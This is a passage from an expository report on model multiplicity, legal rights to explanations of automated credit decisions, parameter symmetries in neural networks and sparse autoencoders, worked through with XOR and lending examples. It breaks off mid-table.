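Suppose two binary features, x1 and x2, are always equal, each value is equally common, and the outcome matches them 90% of the time. A model that uses only x1 has an error of 10%. Scrambling x1 raises this to 50%, so the model's reliance on x1, the ratio of the two errors, is 5. A model that uses only x2 is just as accurate, and its reliance on x1 is 1. Reliance on x1 can therefore range from 1 to 5 among equally accurate models, and we can't tell from the data where in that range the real process lies.

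A narrow range would be more informative. Fisher and colleagues hope that at least one good model relies on each feature about as much as the real process does. The range would then contain the true value. They used similar reasoning to study the COMPAS score, whose formula is secret, and concluded that its main factors were probably not race, sex or features that stand in for them. Their conclusion assumes that one of their models relied on those features as much as COMPAS does.

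Even a feature that every good model needs may not cause the outcome it helps predict. A barometer reading could be essential for forecasting storms from a particular data set, but changing the reading wouldn't change the weather. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recommends studying causes with methods that don't depend on any single model.

### Is one of the good models simple?

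Breiman thought that accuracy usually requires complicated models. Rudin argues that simple models can also be accurate for many problems, because when a large and varied set of models performs well (the Rashomon effect), the set probably includes a simple one.

Her argument starts with noise, meaning that people with the same features can have different outcomes. Noise makes it harder to tell a real pattern from an accident of the training data, so complicated models do worse on new cases and developers move to simpler kinds of model. A larger share of these simpler models perform about equally well. If the set of good models is large enough to include everything close to some complicated function, it also includes any simple function that approximates that function well.

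Adding noise to the XOR problem shows both the argument and a weakness in it. Suppose the four combinations of two binary inputs are equally common. Without noise, XOR makes no errors and a model that always answers 1 is wrong half the time. If noise flips 45% of the outcomes at random, XOR is wrong 45% of the time and the constant model is still wrong 50% of the time. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the simple constant model now counts as good, even though it captures none of the pattern.

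There is good evidence for Rudin's view on tabular data. In the Catalan study, scoring systems had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for people who did and didn't reoffend) of 70.0% on new cases, compared with 70.7% for a much more complicated model. Breiman's results partly fit too. Replacing one decision tree with a "forest" of many trees barely reduced the error on diabetes data, from 25.3% to 24.2%, but reduced the error in recognising letters from 12.4% to 3.4%. Rudin adds that Breiman's trees were not the best possible, because his program chose each question without reconsidering earlier choices.

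Rudin accepts that the argument does not apply to images and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so these problems have little noise, and very complicated networks dominate them. Even on tabular data, a simple model explains its own decisions, not those of the complicated model it replaces. Simple models aren't necessarily unique either, since the 10¹² COMPAS trees were all small.

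### Making the models agree

Breiman's remedy was to average many competing models. He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which an average of small models was more accurate and more stable than a single model. Averaging gives each person one answer, but it makes the reasons for that answer harder to understand.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the good models produces, so that each assessment still comes from one readable model. On people released in 2019, this method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 64.6% for ordinary scoring models. It flagged 27.8% of the people who didn't reoffend, down from 43.0%, but missed 31.1% of those who did, up from 17.0%.

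*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents methods for changing models' predictions until they agree. The most effective one finds two models that disagree about a group of cases and corrects the one that fits held-out data worse. Suppose one model gives a group a 30% chance of reoffending, another gives it 70%, and the true rate in the held-out data is 60%. The method moves the 30% prediction partly toward the true rate and partly toward the models' original average of 50%. With equal weights, it becomes 55%. The 70% prediction now fits worse than the corrected one, so the same rule moves it to 55% too.

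With 25 good models, the method reduced the rate of disagreement by more than 99% on COMPAS and on an income data set. Compared with simple averaging, accuracy fell by 0.7% on COMPAS and rose by 0.3% on the income data. But some of this agreement arises because the method pulls predictions toward a common average. In the example, both models end at 55% although the true rate is 60%.

Haghighat and colleagues propose training one readable model to imitate the reconciled predictions. That would give people a single account to examine, but it would describe a new model. Averaging also produces a new model. The average of the two XOR networks still computes XOR on binary inputs, but at (0.5, 0.5) it outputs 0.5, which neither original network does.

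## What can be told to someone who is owed reasons for an automated decision?

A lender can tell a refused applicant which data it used, what score the model gave, and which changes would have led to approval. Anyone with the application and the model can check these statements. There is usually no single correct list of main reasons, because several lists may be accurate and the model doesn't determine which is best. European and American law both require lenders to give reasons but largely leave the choice of list to them.

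### The right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. When a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, Article 22 lets the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

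Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble mentions such a right, but recitals aren't binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that sceptics relied on this point, while Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the GDPR's rights together required explanation in practice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

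An expert working for the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a year's worth of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule, so that the woman could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used, however complex the system is. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete record of the arithmetic therefore doesn't satisfy the law, even though it is the only account that doesn't require choosing among possible explanations.

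The judges suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. They didn't specify which differences to describe, and usually many would have reversed a refusal. They were stricter about accuracy, saying that the agency must explain any difference between the assessment it reported and the one behind the refusal.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't bar access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did.

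### The AI Act and its uncertain date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if they significantly affect someone in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated; it is enough that it rests mainly on the system's output (recital 171, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* page).

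Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, which the GDPR covers. This seems right for a fully automated refusal. It is less clear for a refusal by a loan officer who gives the score some weight, because the GDPR right concerns fully automated decisions.

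It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026 the EU published amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the main rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amending text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

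Read literally, Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. So a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

Many systems may not be covered even then, because those already on the market by that date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Tech Policy Press (*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*) that a hiring system launched before the deadline could stay outside the Act indefinitely.

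### American refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The lender must name the principal reasons and can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary doesn't set a fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

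In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders in a circular on complex models that they still had to meet the notice requirements if they used machine learning in any part of a credit decision, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. In a second circular, the bureau warned lenders against relying on the checklist of reasons in the official sample forms when none of those reasons fits. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

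The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that uses a neural network still owes specific reasons. It also doesn't show that the bureau thought the circulars were wrong. According to the notice quoted in Mondaq's *CFPB Rescinds 67 Guidance Documents*, the bureau withdrew even lawful guidance and would reissue it only if it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) advises lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

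### One refusal and two honest notices

Suppose a lender gives applicants points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 60. One applicant gets 52, so the lender refuses her and has to name its principal reasons.

The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose them. The lender can find the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These are two different baselines. With invented but possible averages, the results are:

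| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 14 | 2 | 22 | 10 |
| Existing debt | 10 | 20 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Time in current job | 8 | 11 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Payment history | 22 | 16 | −6 | 24 | 2 |
| Total | 52 | 61 | 9 | 75 | 23 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first baseline produces "existing debt and time in current job" and the second produces "income and existing debt". Both notices are truthful, but the first explains why she was refused when other borderline applicants were approved, and the second explains why she scored below the typical applicant. The first seems more useful to someone who plans to apply again.

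Whether the notices agree also depends on how many reasons they give. If each gives one, the first lists debt and the second lists income. If each gives three, they list the same factors in a different order. If each gave four, they would list different factors again, because her payment history is worse than the average applicant's but better than that of people who just passed.

In this model each factor adds its points separately, so the standard attribution methods agree once the lender has chosen a baseline. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on others. Suppose the lender also deducts 12 points from anyone with both a low income and a short time in their job. She has both, so her score falls to 40. We can compare her with a borderline applicant who has the averages in the third column and no deduction.

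If we replace just one of her factors with the borderline applicant's, her score rises most for time in job, by 3 + 12 = 15 points, compared with 14 for income and 10 for debt. Shapley values, which average over every order of replacing the factors, split the 12-point deduction equally between income and time in job. Debt then becomes the main reason, with 10 points, followed by time in job with 9 and income with 8, even though the model and the baseline are the same.

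The lender might also want to suggest how she could qualify next time, although Regulation B doesn't require this. Without the deduction, she needs eight more points. Suppose she gains one point for every $1,000 of debt she repays or $2,000 of extra annual income, and two points for each further year in her job. She could repay $8,000, earn $16,000 more a year, stay in her job for four more years, or repay $4,000 and stay for two. All of these suggestions are correct, but they would require very different things of her, and the lender may not know which she could manage.

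### Choosing the convenient explanation

A lender can use this freedom to protect itself. If it doesn't want to draw attention to how it treats people on low incomes, it can compare the applicant with those who just passed and give two reasons. The notice is then true but doesn't mention income. The ban on leaving out a principal reason does little to prevent this, because the method determines which reasons are principal.

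Explanation methods often disagree, and even two runs of SHAP can give different results, so a lender could easily choose the explanation that suits it. It could also rerun the software until it got an explanation it liked. Many practitioners have no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations, so a convenient choice might not feel dishonest to them.

None of this shows how often companies exploit the opportunity. The Austrian case is closer to real practice, since the agency's account apparently didn't match the assessment that led to the refusal. That mismatch is evidence that the explanation was wrong, but the court did not find that the agency chose it deliberately.

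As a partial remedy, the lender could set its baseline, method and number of reasons before it sees any applications, and use them for everyone. It could still choose a method that generally suits it, but it couldn't pick a different one for each awkward case. A single notice wouldn't reveal such a bias, but a regulator with the model and a few thousand applications could recalculate the reasons by several methods and check whether the notices omitted one factor unusually often.

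### Can a lender justify a refusal that another good model would reverse?

An applicant who accepts the lender's reasons may still ask why the lender used this model. In 2022 Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argued that the existence of many equally accurate models creates a crisis of justifiability. Haghighat and colleagues give the example of a loan that one model refuses and an equally accurate one would approve. The applicant may then have grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective.

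The argument is strongest against a lender that defends refusing an applicant by citing its model's accuracy. If an equally accurate model would have approved her, accuracy is no reason to prefer the refusal. The lender needs another reason for choosing its model, and may have none beyond the random numbers used to start training. This matters only for people on whom good models disagree. They may be a minority, as they were in the Catalan prison study.

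One reply is that a rule isn't arbitrary just because another rule was possible. If a town sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who goes at 55 can't escape a fine by pointing out that 60 would have been just as sensible. The town announced the limit and applies it to everyone. Similarly, a lender that uses one model for all its applicants hasn't singled anyone out.

This answers the charge of favouritism well, but drivers can see a speed limit and slow down, while applicants usually can't see the model. The lender can also check the results of other good models before it refuses someone. If 24 of 25 equally good models would approve her, the lender will find it hard to defend refusing her because it picked the twenty-fifth, however consistently it uses that model. Consistency can make things worse if many lenders buy the same model, because the same people are refused by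 all of them.

When good models disagree about an applicant, the lender could send the case to a person for review. This is a more modest policy than approving everyone whom at least one good model accepts, which would probably mean more loans to people who can't repay them. Similarly, giving prisoners their lowest risk score missed more of those who reoffended.

Haghighat and colleagues argue that their reconciled predictions are harder to challenge than any single model's, though an applicant could still object that some of the agreement is artificial.

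### Facts that don't depend on the explanation

Even when a lender has several valid explanations to choose from, the one it gives must be true. If it tells an applicant that repaying $8,000 would have been enough for approval, we can lower her debt by that amount in the input and run the model again to see whether it approves her. The same test applies to any other change the lender might cite.

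To repeat a decision, the lender needs to keep the application as the model received it, the exact version of the model, the score and the pass mark. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, the information they used to evaluate them and the reasons they gave for 25 months. Those records alone aren't enough to repeat the decision if the lender has since replaced the model.

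Accurate records also let applicants find mistakes in their data, which may help them more than any ranking of reasons. If a lender recorded an applicant's debt as $30,000 when it was $20,000, she can ask for a correction and a new decision without knowing which factor mattered most. The Court of Justice treats access to the data as separate from the right to an explanation, and has held that this access can extend to a credit profile that a company generated.

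The lender can also tell the refused applicant how it chose its reasons, and one sentence is enough: "We compared you with people who narrowly qualified and listed the two factors on which you fell furthest short." Neither the GDPR nor Regulation B expressly requires this disclosure, but it lets an auditor who has the model and the comparison data reproduce the list. If the lender considers the model a trade secret, a regulator or court can run the check without giving the applicant the formula.

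## How many settings of the weights compute the same function?

For almost any neural network, infinitely many settings of the weights compute the same function. A lender that wants to repeat a decision has to keep its model's weights, but someone could change most of them without changing the output for any applicant. Researchers call such a change a parameter symmetry.

Symmetries matter for any explanation that mentions a network's internal numbers. If two settings of the weights compute the same function, a statement about a weight that is true of only one of them can't be the reason for anything the function does.

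### Reordering, rescaling and flipping signs

We can reorder the units of any hidden layer, along with their weights, just as we swapped the two units of the XOR network. A layer with n units has n! possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) gives the number for 128 units as about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵. If there are several hidden layers, the total is the product of their numbers of orders. We can remove this redundancy, for example by always listing the units in order of their biases. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) shows that the remaining settings fill only 1/n! of the original space.

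Rescaling works because ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z) for any positive number λ. We can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ. With λ = 2 for the second unit, the XOR network becomes

output = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 2)

The outgoing weight has changed from −2 to −1, and every output is the same as before. Since λ can be any positive number, this symmetry alone gives infinitely many settings.

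Rescaling makes only one degree of freedom redundant per hidden unit, however. In the XOR network, this makes two of the nine parameters redundant, counting the biases that are zero. Deng and colleagues calculate that in a deep network with W units in every layer, the redundant share is only about 1/(W + 1).

Networks that use tanh can't be rescaled in this way, but tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Ten tanh units in one layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, each with 2¹⁰ patterns of sign flips, which gives about 3.7 billion equivalent settings.

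### Attention heads

In an attention head, each position's state x gives a query, xW_Q, and a key, xW_K. The dot product of one position's query with another's key is a score, which determines how much information passes between them. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W_Q by W_Q·A and W_K by W_K·A⁻ᵀ (the inverse of A, transposed). The score between states x and y is then

(xW_Q·A)(yW_K·A⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = xW_Q·A·A⁻¹·W_Kᵀyᵀ = xW_Q·W_Kᵀyᵀ

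so A cancels out. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a score of 3 + 2 = 5. If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (1, 3) and the key becomes (2, 1), and the score is 2 + 3 = 5.

A head also has a value matrix and an output matrix, which determine what information it passes on, and a second invertible matrix can cancel between them. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that these changes and reordering the heads are the only ways to change the weights of a standard attention layer without changing its function. The theorem assumes that each matrix has the highest rank its shape allows and that no two heads have the same product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Almost all settings satisfy both conditions. The second is necessary because one head can be split into two with the same scores. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*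 (2025) gives an example in which the two heads contribute 30% and 70% of the original head's output, though any shares that add up to 100% would work.

If each head works with lists of 128 numbers, A contains 128² = 16,384 numbers that we can choose almost freely. But many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Tran and colleagues prove that in these models A can only rotate and rescale each pair separately, which leaves 128 free numbers. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the freedom in the value and output matrices.

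Dividing attention among several heads also reduces redundancy. In a standard layer with h heads, the two invertible matrices per head account for 1/(2h) of the parameters, which is half for one head and about 6% for eight. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) argues that multiple heads help because they reduce this redundancy, and estimates that about 90% of the parameters are meaningful under some ways of counting.

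Another symmetry affects the whole transformer. Each layer adds its result to a running state, often called the residual stream. Many models normalise this state with RMSNorm, which divides it by the typical size of its entries. Rotating the state doesn't change that size, just as rotating (3, 4) to (5, 0) doesn't change its length. We can therefore rotate the state throughout the model without changing the outputs, provided we adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, as *ARO* (2026) describes.

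### Recovering the weights from the function

Reordering and rescaling the units are the only redundancies in the two-unit XOR network. Let s = x1 + x2. The output is flat up to s = 0, rises with slope 1 until s = 1, then falls with slope −1. A ReLU unit bends the function only where its sum is zero, so one unit must switch at s = 0 and the other at s = 1. The slope changes by 1 at the first bend and by −2 at the second, which fixes the product of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Finally, the output is flat below s = 0 only if both units are off there, so only their order and scales remain free.

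This argument needs the outputs for all real inputs, since the alternative XOR network gives the same outputs for the four binary ones.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that reordering hidden units and flipping signs are the only ways to change the weights of a tanh network with one hidden layer without changing its function, provided that no unit can be removed without changing the function. Charles Fefferman later extended the result to deep tanh networks under conditions that almost all weight settings satisfy.

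ReLU networks are harder, and most of the theorems about them use bends, as in the XOR example. In a deep network, the boundary where a later unit switches on bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, and these bends reveal how the two units are connected. In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used these bends to recover the weights of deep networks by querying the networks at chosen inputs. According to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, their theorem requires each unit's boundary to cross the boundaries of all the units in the adjacent layers.

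In the same year, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that, in networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, some settings of the weights are determined by their function up to reordering and rescaling. They did not count certain exceptional settings as alternatives. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions under which two networks that agree on a limited region of inputs must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling, and therefore agree on all inputs.

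Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, remove most of the restrictions on shape. They prove that every fully connected ReLU network design with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has identifiable settings, and that these settings fill a region with positive volume. The "most" in their title refers to designs, so it doesn't mean that most trained networks are identifiable.

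### Hidden symmetries

Some ReLU networks have further redundancies, which researchers call hidden symmetries. The simplest involve dead units, which never switch on. If we add the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) to the XOR network and only use inputs between 0 and 1, the unit is dead, so its outgoing weight can be any number. An input of (2, 2) would switch it on, so this redundancy depends on which inputs we allow.

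If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything without changing the function. In the XOR network, the unused unit h3 = ReLU(x1) let the hidden state identify all four binary inputs. If we change it to ReLU(x1 + x2), the network computes the same function, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) again share a hidden state. So we can't tell from the function alone whether the hidden state preserves the input.

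Hidden symmetries can also occur when every unit is needed. These two formulas give the same output for all real inputs:

ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2)

ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(−x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2)

The formulas ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) and ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(−x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2) compute the same function. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, their difference is x1 + x2 − (x1 + x2) = 0. The function bends along three different lines, so no network with fewer than three hidden units can compute it. But no reordering or positive rescaling of the hidden units turns one formula into the other. For the input (1, 0), the hidden state is (1, 0, 0) in the first and (0, 0, 1) in the second. Grillo and Montúfar prove that in some deep networks from which no unit can be removed, the weights can even vary continuously without changing the function, in ways that rescaling doesn't explain.

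Deng and colleagues nevertheless prove that, among sufficiently smooth changes to the weights, reordering and positive rescaling are the only symmetries that hold for every setting of a ReLU network's weights. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. Hidden symmetries fall outside this result because each depends on some coincidence in the weights, such as an outgoing weight of exactly zero or incoming weights that cancel. It is less clear how often training produces such coincidences. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, report an experiment in which hidden symmetries were less likely in wider networks and more likely in deeper ones.

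For transformers, even the list of symmetries is incomplete. Tran and colleagues know of no work that covers all the redundancies across the layers of a deep model.

### Notation and computation

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose a test for claims about a network's internals. If a change of weights that preserves the function also changes some quantity, that quantity belongs to the choice of weights and not to the model's function. What passes the test depends on where in the network we look:

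| Place in the network | Allowed changes | Depends on the notation | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer | Reorder units, rescale them by positive factors | A unit's number, the size of one weight or activation | The inputs for which a unit is on, products of weights along a path from input to output |
| tanh layer | Reorder units, flip signs | A unit's number, the sign of its activation | The absolute size of its activation |
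| Queries and keys | Apply any invertible matrix | A single direction, the angle between two queries | The scores, the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ |
| Running state with RMSNorm | Rotate | A single coordinate | Lengths, distances and angles |
| Scores before softmax | Add a constant to all of them | The size of one score | Differences between scores, probabilities |

The path products come from *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021). In the XOR network, the path from x1 through the second unit to the output has the product 1 × (−2) = −2. After the rescaling above, it is 2 × (−1), which is also −2. Hidden symmetries can change some of the entries in the last column. For instance, the units in the pair of three-unit formulas are on for different inputs. These changes don't affect attribution scores that depend only on the function, such as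 integrated gradients.

The angle between two queries can be misleading, because it can change while every attention score stays the same. The matrix A used above turns the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, into (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, without changing any score. The original right angle therefore doesn't show that the head responds to two unrelated things. Rotary encoding rules out this particular change if the two coordinates form one of its pairs, but Yao and colleagues show that angles still aren't fixed in general.

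We have more reason to treat an individual ReLU unit as a real part of the computation, because rotating the list of numbers that enters a ReLU can change the result. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). According to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), a unit in an ordinary network can only be rescaled without changing the function, whereas the output space of an attention head can undergo any invertible transformation. ReLU therefore depends on particular axes, unlike attention heads and the running state. This makes single units reasonable objects to study, though it doesn't guarantee that each one stands for a single concept.

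The same test applies to interventions. For the input (1, 1), setting the second hidden unit of the XOR network to zero changes the output from 0 to 2 in both the original network and the rescaled one. Adding 1 to that unit changes the output to −2 in the original network and −1 in the rescaled one. A claim such as "increasing this unit by 1 has a large effect" is therefore incomplete without the unit's normal range.

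A bank's model has one definite set of weights, so a statement about those weights is as factual as any other, and their sizes matter for some purposes. Rounding, for example, affects large and small numbers differently, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the freedom in an attention head's value and output matrices to find rotations that make a model easier to round. But the large size of a certain weight doesn't explain why the model refused an applicant, because we can make that weight small, adjust its neighbours and still get the same refusal.

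### Comparing separately trained networks

Symmetries alone can make two networks' weights very different, so comparing the raw weights is of little use. Averaging them can be worse, because the resulting network may compute a different function. If we average the XOR network with a copy whose hidden units are swapped, both hidden units become ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5), each with an outgoing weight of −0.5. The outputs for the four binary inputs are then 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, although both original networks compute XOR exactly.

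Researchers avoid this by first reordering and transforming one network to match the other as closely as possible. If the error then stays low along the straight line between the two settings, they probably differed mostly in notation. Tran and colleagues tried this on transformers. When they had retrained only the first attention layer from different random starts, matching reduced the rise in error along the line between two small models to 7–12% of its original size.

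But when they retrained the whole model, the low-error path appeared only on small data sets, not on ImageNet or any of three large text collections. This suggests that large models trained separately differ by more than the known symmetries. The evidence isn't conclusive, since there may be unknown symmetries across layers, and there is no general way to confirm that a program has found the best match.

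### Similar hidden states can be misleading

Researchers often compare networks with each other, or with brains, by asking which inputs have similar hidden states. A common measure is the dot product between the states for each pair of inputs. In the XOR network, the state for (1, 1) is (2, 1), and its dot product with the state for either (1, 0) or (0, 1) is 2. Adding a third unit, ReLU(10·x1), with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't change the function, but it raises the dot product with (1, 0) to 102 and leaves the one with (0, 1) at 2. By this measure, (1, 1) is now far more similar to (1, 0) than to (0, 1).

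Theiss, Saxe and colleagues show in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) that this problem is general for networks with one hidden layer. All the symmetries they consider affect hidden states by adding, duplicating or rescaling units, or by reversing those steps. Extra units allow more variation in the pattern of similarities, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function.

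In high-dimensional data such as images, that limit is usually as wide as possible when there are no more test inputs than input features. A ReLU network can then be rewritten so that the correlation between its pattern of similarities and any chosen pattern is as close as we like to 1 or −1. For 100 test images, 4,949 extra hidden units are enough. A strong match between a network's hidden states and brain recordings therefore does not by itself show that the two compute the same thing.

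These are constructed networks, and training may not produce anything so extreme. Theiss and colleagues also found that uniqueness can be restored by choosing, among all the settings that compute a function, one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This removes useless units, which add to the sum and contribute nothing to the function. Each remaining unit has incoming and outgoing weights of equal overall size. Under some further conditions, all such settings have the same pattern of similarities, however many units are available. The conditions hold for all six two-unit ReLU networks that the researchers obtained by training on XOR. Developers often penalise large weights during training, which pushes networks towards this minimum but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

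### What models with identical outputs share

Symmetries leave more in common at the last layer. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider two models that give identical output scores for every input, even if their designs and weights are otherwise unrelated. Let h(x) and h*(x) be their final hidden states, each a list of d numbers, and let U and U* be the matrices that turn these states into scores. There are two conditions:

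1. The final states vary in all d dimensions. Formally, the states h(x) span the whole space.
2. Both matrices have rank d, so no change in the final state is invisible in the scores.

Since U*h*(x) = Uh(x) and U* maps different states to different score vectors, h*(x) = M·h(x), where M is the same matrix for every input. The conditions also ensure that M is invertible. If the models add a bias to each score, the states can also differ by a constant shift, so the map between them is an invertible affine map.

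The XOR networks show why the second condition matters. They have two hidden units but only one output, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. Their outputs agree on the four binary inputs, but only the original network gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same hidden state, so no matrix can map its hidden states to the other network's. Language models have many more possible tokens than numbers in the final state, which makes the condition much easier to meet. But a language model's probabilities determine its scores only up to a shared constant, so the two output matrices can also differ by one vector added to every row.

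Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version, in which models with similar outputs have final states that nearly match after a linear map. The match can be poor if U* shrinks some directions almost to zero, because the states can then differ a lot while the scores differ only slightly.

When an affine map relates the hidden states of two models, a linear probe (a simple formula trained to read some property from the hidden state) that works on one model has an equivalent for the other. Lengths and angles can change, and so can the relation between a probe and a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that researchers add to the state to change a model's behaviour. Suppose both are (1, 1) and we double the first coordinate of every state. The steering vector must then become (2, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1) to have the same effects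 as before. Yao and colleagues point out that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object even when they contain the same numbers.

Lee and Kondor used a related method to transfer safety monitors from the language model Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labelled examples from Mistral-7B. The method matches only the directions that a given set of probes can detect, and it can reveal cases that the transferred monitor doesn't cover. Their theorem about identical outputs applies only to the final layer. Two models can agree on every output and still have hidden states at earlier layers that no affine map connects.

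## Are the features found inside a network unique?

The features researchers find inside a network are usually not unique. Two runs of the same method on the same model can produce noticeably different lists of features, and even a single list may allow several descriptions of the same hidden state. Common features tend to reappear from run to run, but rare ones often don't.

### Hidden states as sums of directions

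A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so looking at units one at a time explains little. One widely held explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, each as a direction in the hidden state rather than as a single unit. Any one text involves only a few of these concepts. If this is right, each hidden state is roughly a sum of a few directions from a much longer list, called a dictionary.

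A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to find such a dictionary. Its first part, the encoder, turns a hidden state h into a code z, which has one number for each direction, most of them zero:

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

Here σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many of the numbers to zero. The second part, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its number in the code and adds up the results:

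ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions. Training adjusts both parts on millions of hidden states to make this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(sum of the numbers in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that favours codes with few active directions, and λ sets its strength. Developers fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling those lengths and halving the numbers in the codes. A common variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in each code.

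The dictionary usually has many more directions than the hidden state has numbers. This lets it cover many concepts, but also lets different combinations of directions add up to the same state.

### Four codes for one hidden state

The XOR network's hidden state for the input (1, 1) is (2, 1). Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and a code may use two of them, with no negative numbers. Four of the six possible pairs reproduce (2, 1) exactly:

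| Code for (2, 1) | Sum of the numbers | Contributions to the output, h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of (1, 0) and 1 of (0, 1) | 3 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
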